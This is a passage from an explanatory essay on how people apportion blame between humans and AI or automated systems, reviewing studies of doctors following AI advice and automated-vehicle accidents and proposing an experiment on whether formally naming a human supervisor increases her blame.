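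When the dose and the harm were the same, the doctor was rated 1.2 points higher in 2020 if the AI had agreed, and 0.4 points higher in 2023. The two surveys used different recruitment companies, so attitudes may have changed less than this suggests. The German results were less uniform, but both the 248 doctors and the 1,358 members of the public thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's standard advice than to reject it.

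These ratings measure reasonableness, so they do not show how many people would have found the doctor liable. They do show that agreeing with a machine can protect someone even when the machine is wrong. Tobia and colleagues point out that the two highest-rated decisions were those in which the doctor followed bad advice. Ruth Hale may therefore be safer approving a doubtful refund than refusing it.

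### When people blame the machine more

Some experiments have found the opposite bias. Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado compared automated vehicles with human drivers in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). People considered how difficult the situation was, but they blamed the automated vehicles more, even when the situation might be harder for a machine than for a person.

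That comparison was between a machine and a person, each driving alone. In Awad's earlier studies, the machine's blame rating fell when a person shared the driving and both made the mistake. The two findings are compatible if people hold machines to a high standard but relax it when they can also blame a human. A company whose vehicles have no supervisor might then face more public anger after an accident than the grocery company, which has Parry as its supervisor.

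Peng Liu and Yong Du reported in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) that people blamed the automation more than the human even when the two shared the driving. This is harder to reconcile with Awad's findings. In Awad's studies, when only one of the two drivers made a mistake, whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference to the blame. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on details of the accident, including whether one party erred or both did.

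### What counts as too much

The experiments use different benchmarks, so "too much blame" means something different in each.

| Experiment | Benchmark | What a difference from it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Awad, shared driving | A machine that also made a mistake | People are more lenient with the machine |
| Avery, crashes | An equal split between driver and AI | People put most of the fault on the driver, perhaps correctly |
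| Avery, bail | A human expert who gave the same advice | An AI adviser shifts fault to the judge |
| Radiology, 2025 | A radiologist without AI | AI changes the doctor's risk of losing |
| Radiology, 2026 | A radiologist who reads the scan twice | Visible care reduces that risk |
| Chemotherapy | The same dose against the AI's advice | Agreement with the AI protects the doctor |

None of these benchmarks measures how much control the human had. Researchers could measure this by first testing real supervisors in a simulator. Suppose 5 per cent of them could stop a vehicle with two seconds' warning while watching six vehicles, and 80 per cent could with ten seconds' warning while watching one. If members of the public then gave the supervisor 60 points of blame in the first case and 65 in the second, they would be allowing far too little for her lack of control in the first. Ratings of 10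 and 65 would be much easier to defend.

### An experiment on naming

None of these studies varied whether anyone had formally named the supervisor. Avery told every participant in the bail experiment that the judge was "ultimately responsible", and the radiologists and cancer doctors had the same professional duties throughout. Liu and Wu did vary a statement about doctors' responsibility, but measured the accuracy of diagnoses, not blame. We therefore don't know whether putting Parry's name on a form would make people blame her more than they already would for being at the screen.

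A suitable experiment would describe the delivery accident in four versions. In two, the city's form names Parry as the responsible supervisor, and in the other two it names nobody. Within each pair, she has either two seconds to act and six vehicles to supervise, or ten seconds and one vehicle. Her job and her actions are the same in all four versions. Participants rate Parry, the operations manager, the grocery company and the provider separately, so that blaming one does not automatically excuse another, and then decide whether each should pay damages.

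If the form adds 15 points to Parry's blame when she has two seconds, and she could do no more to prevent the accident than an unnamed supervisor could, then naming her has led people to blame her more than her control justifies. If it adds points only when she has ten seconds, people may be treating the form as a reminder of a duty she could have carried out. The companies' blame ratings also matter, because naming Parry could reduce their blame without increasing hers.

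The experiment would need about 1,130 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effect of naming at two seconds and its effect at ten, if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points. Further versions could name the operations manager instead, or add the number of vehicles and the length of the warning to the form. Small groups could also discuss the case before deciding, as real juries do, because discussion can push people towards more extreme views.
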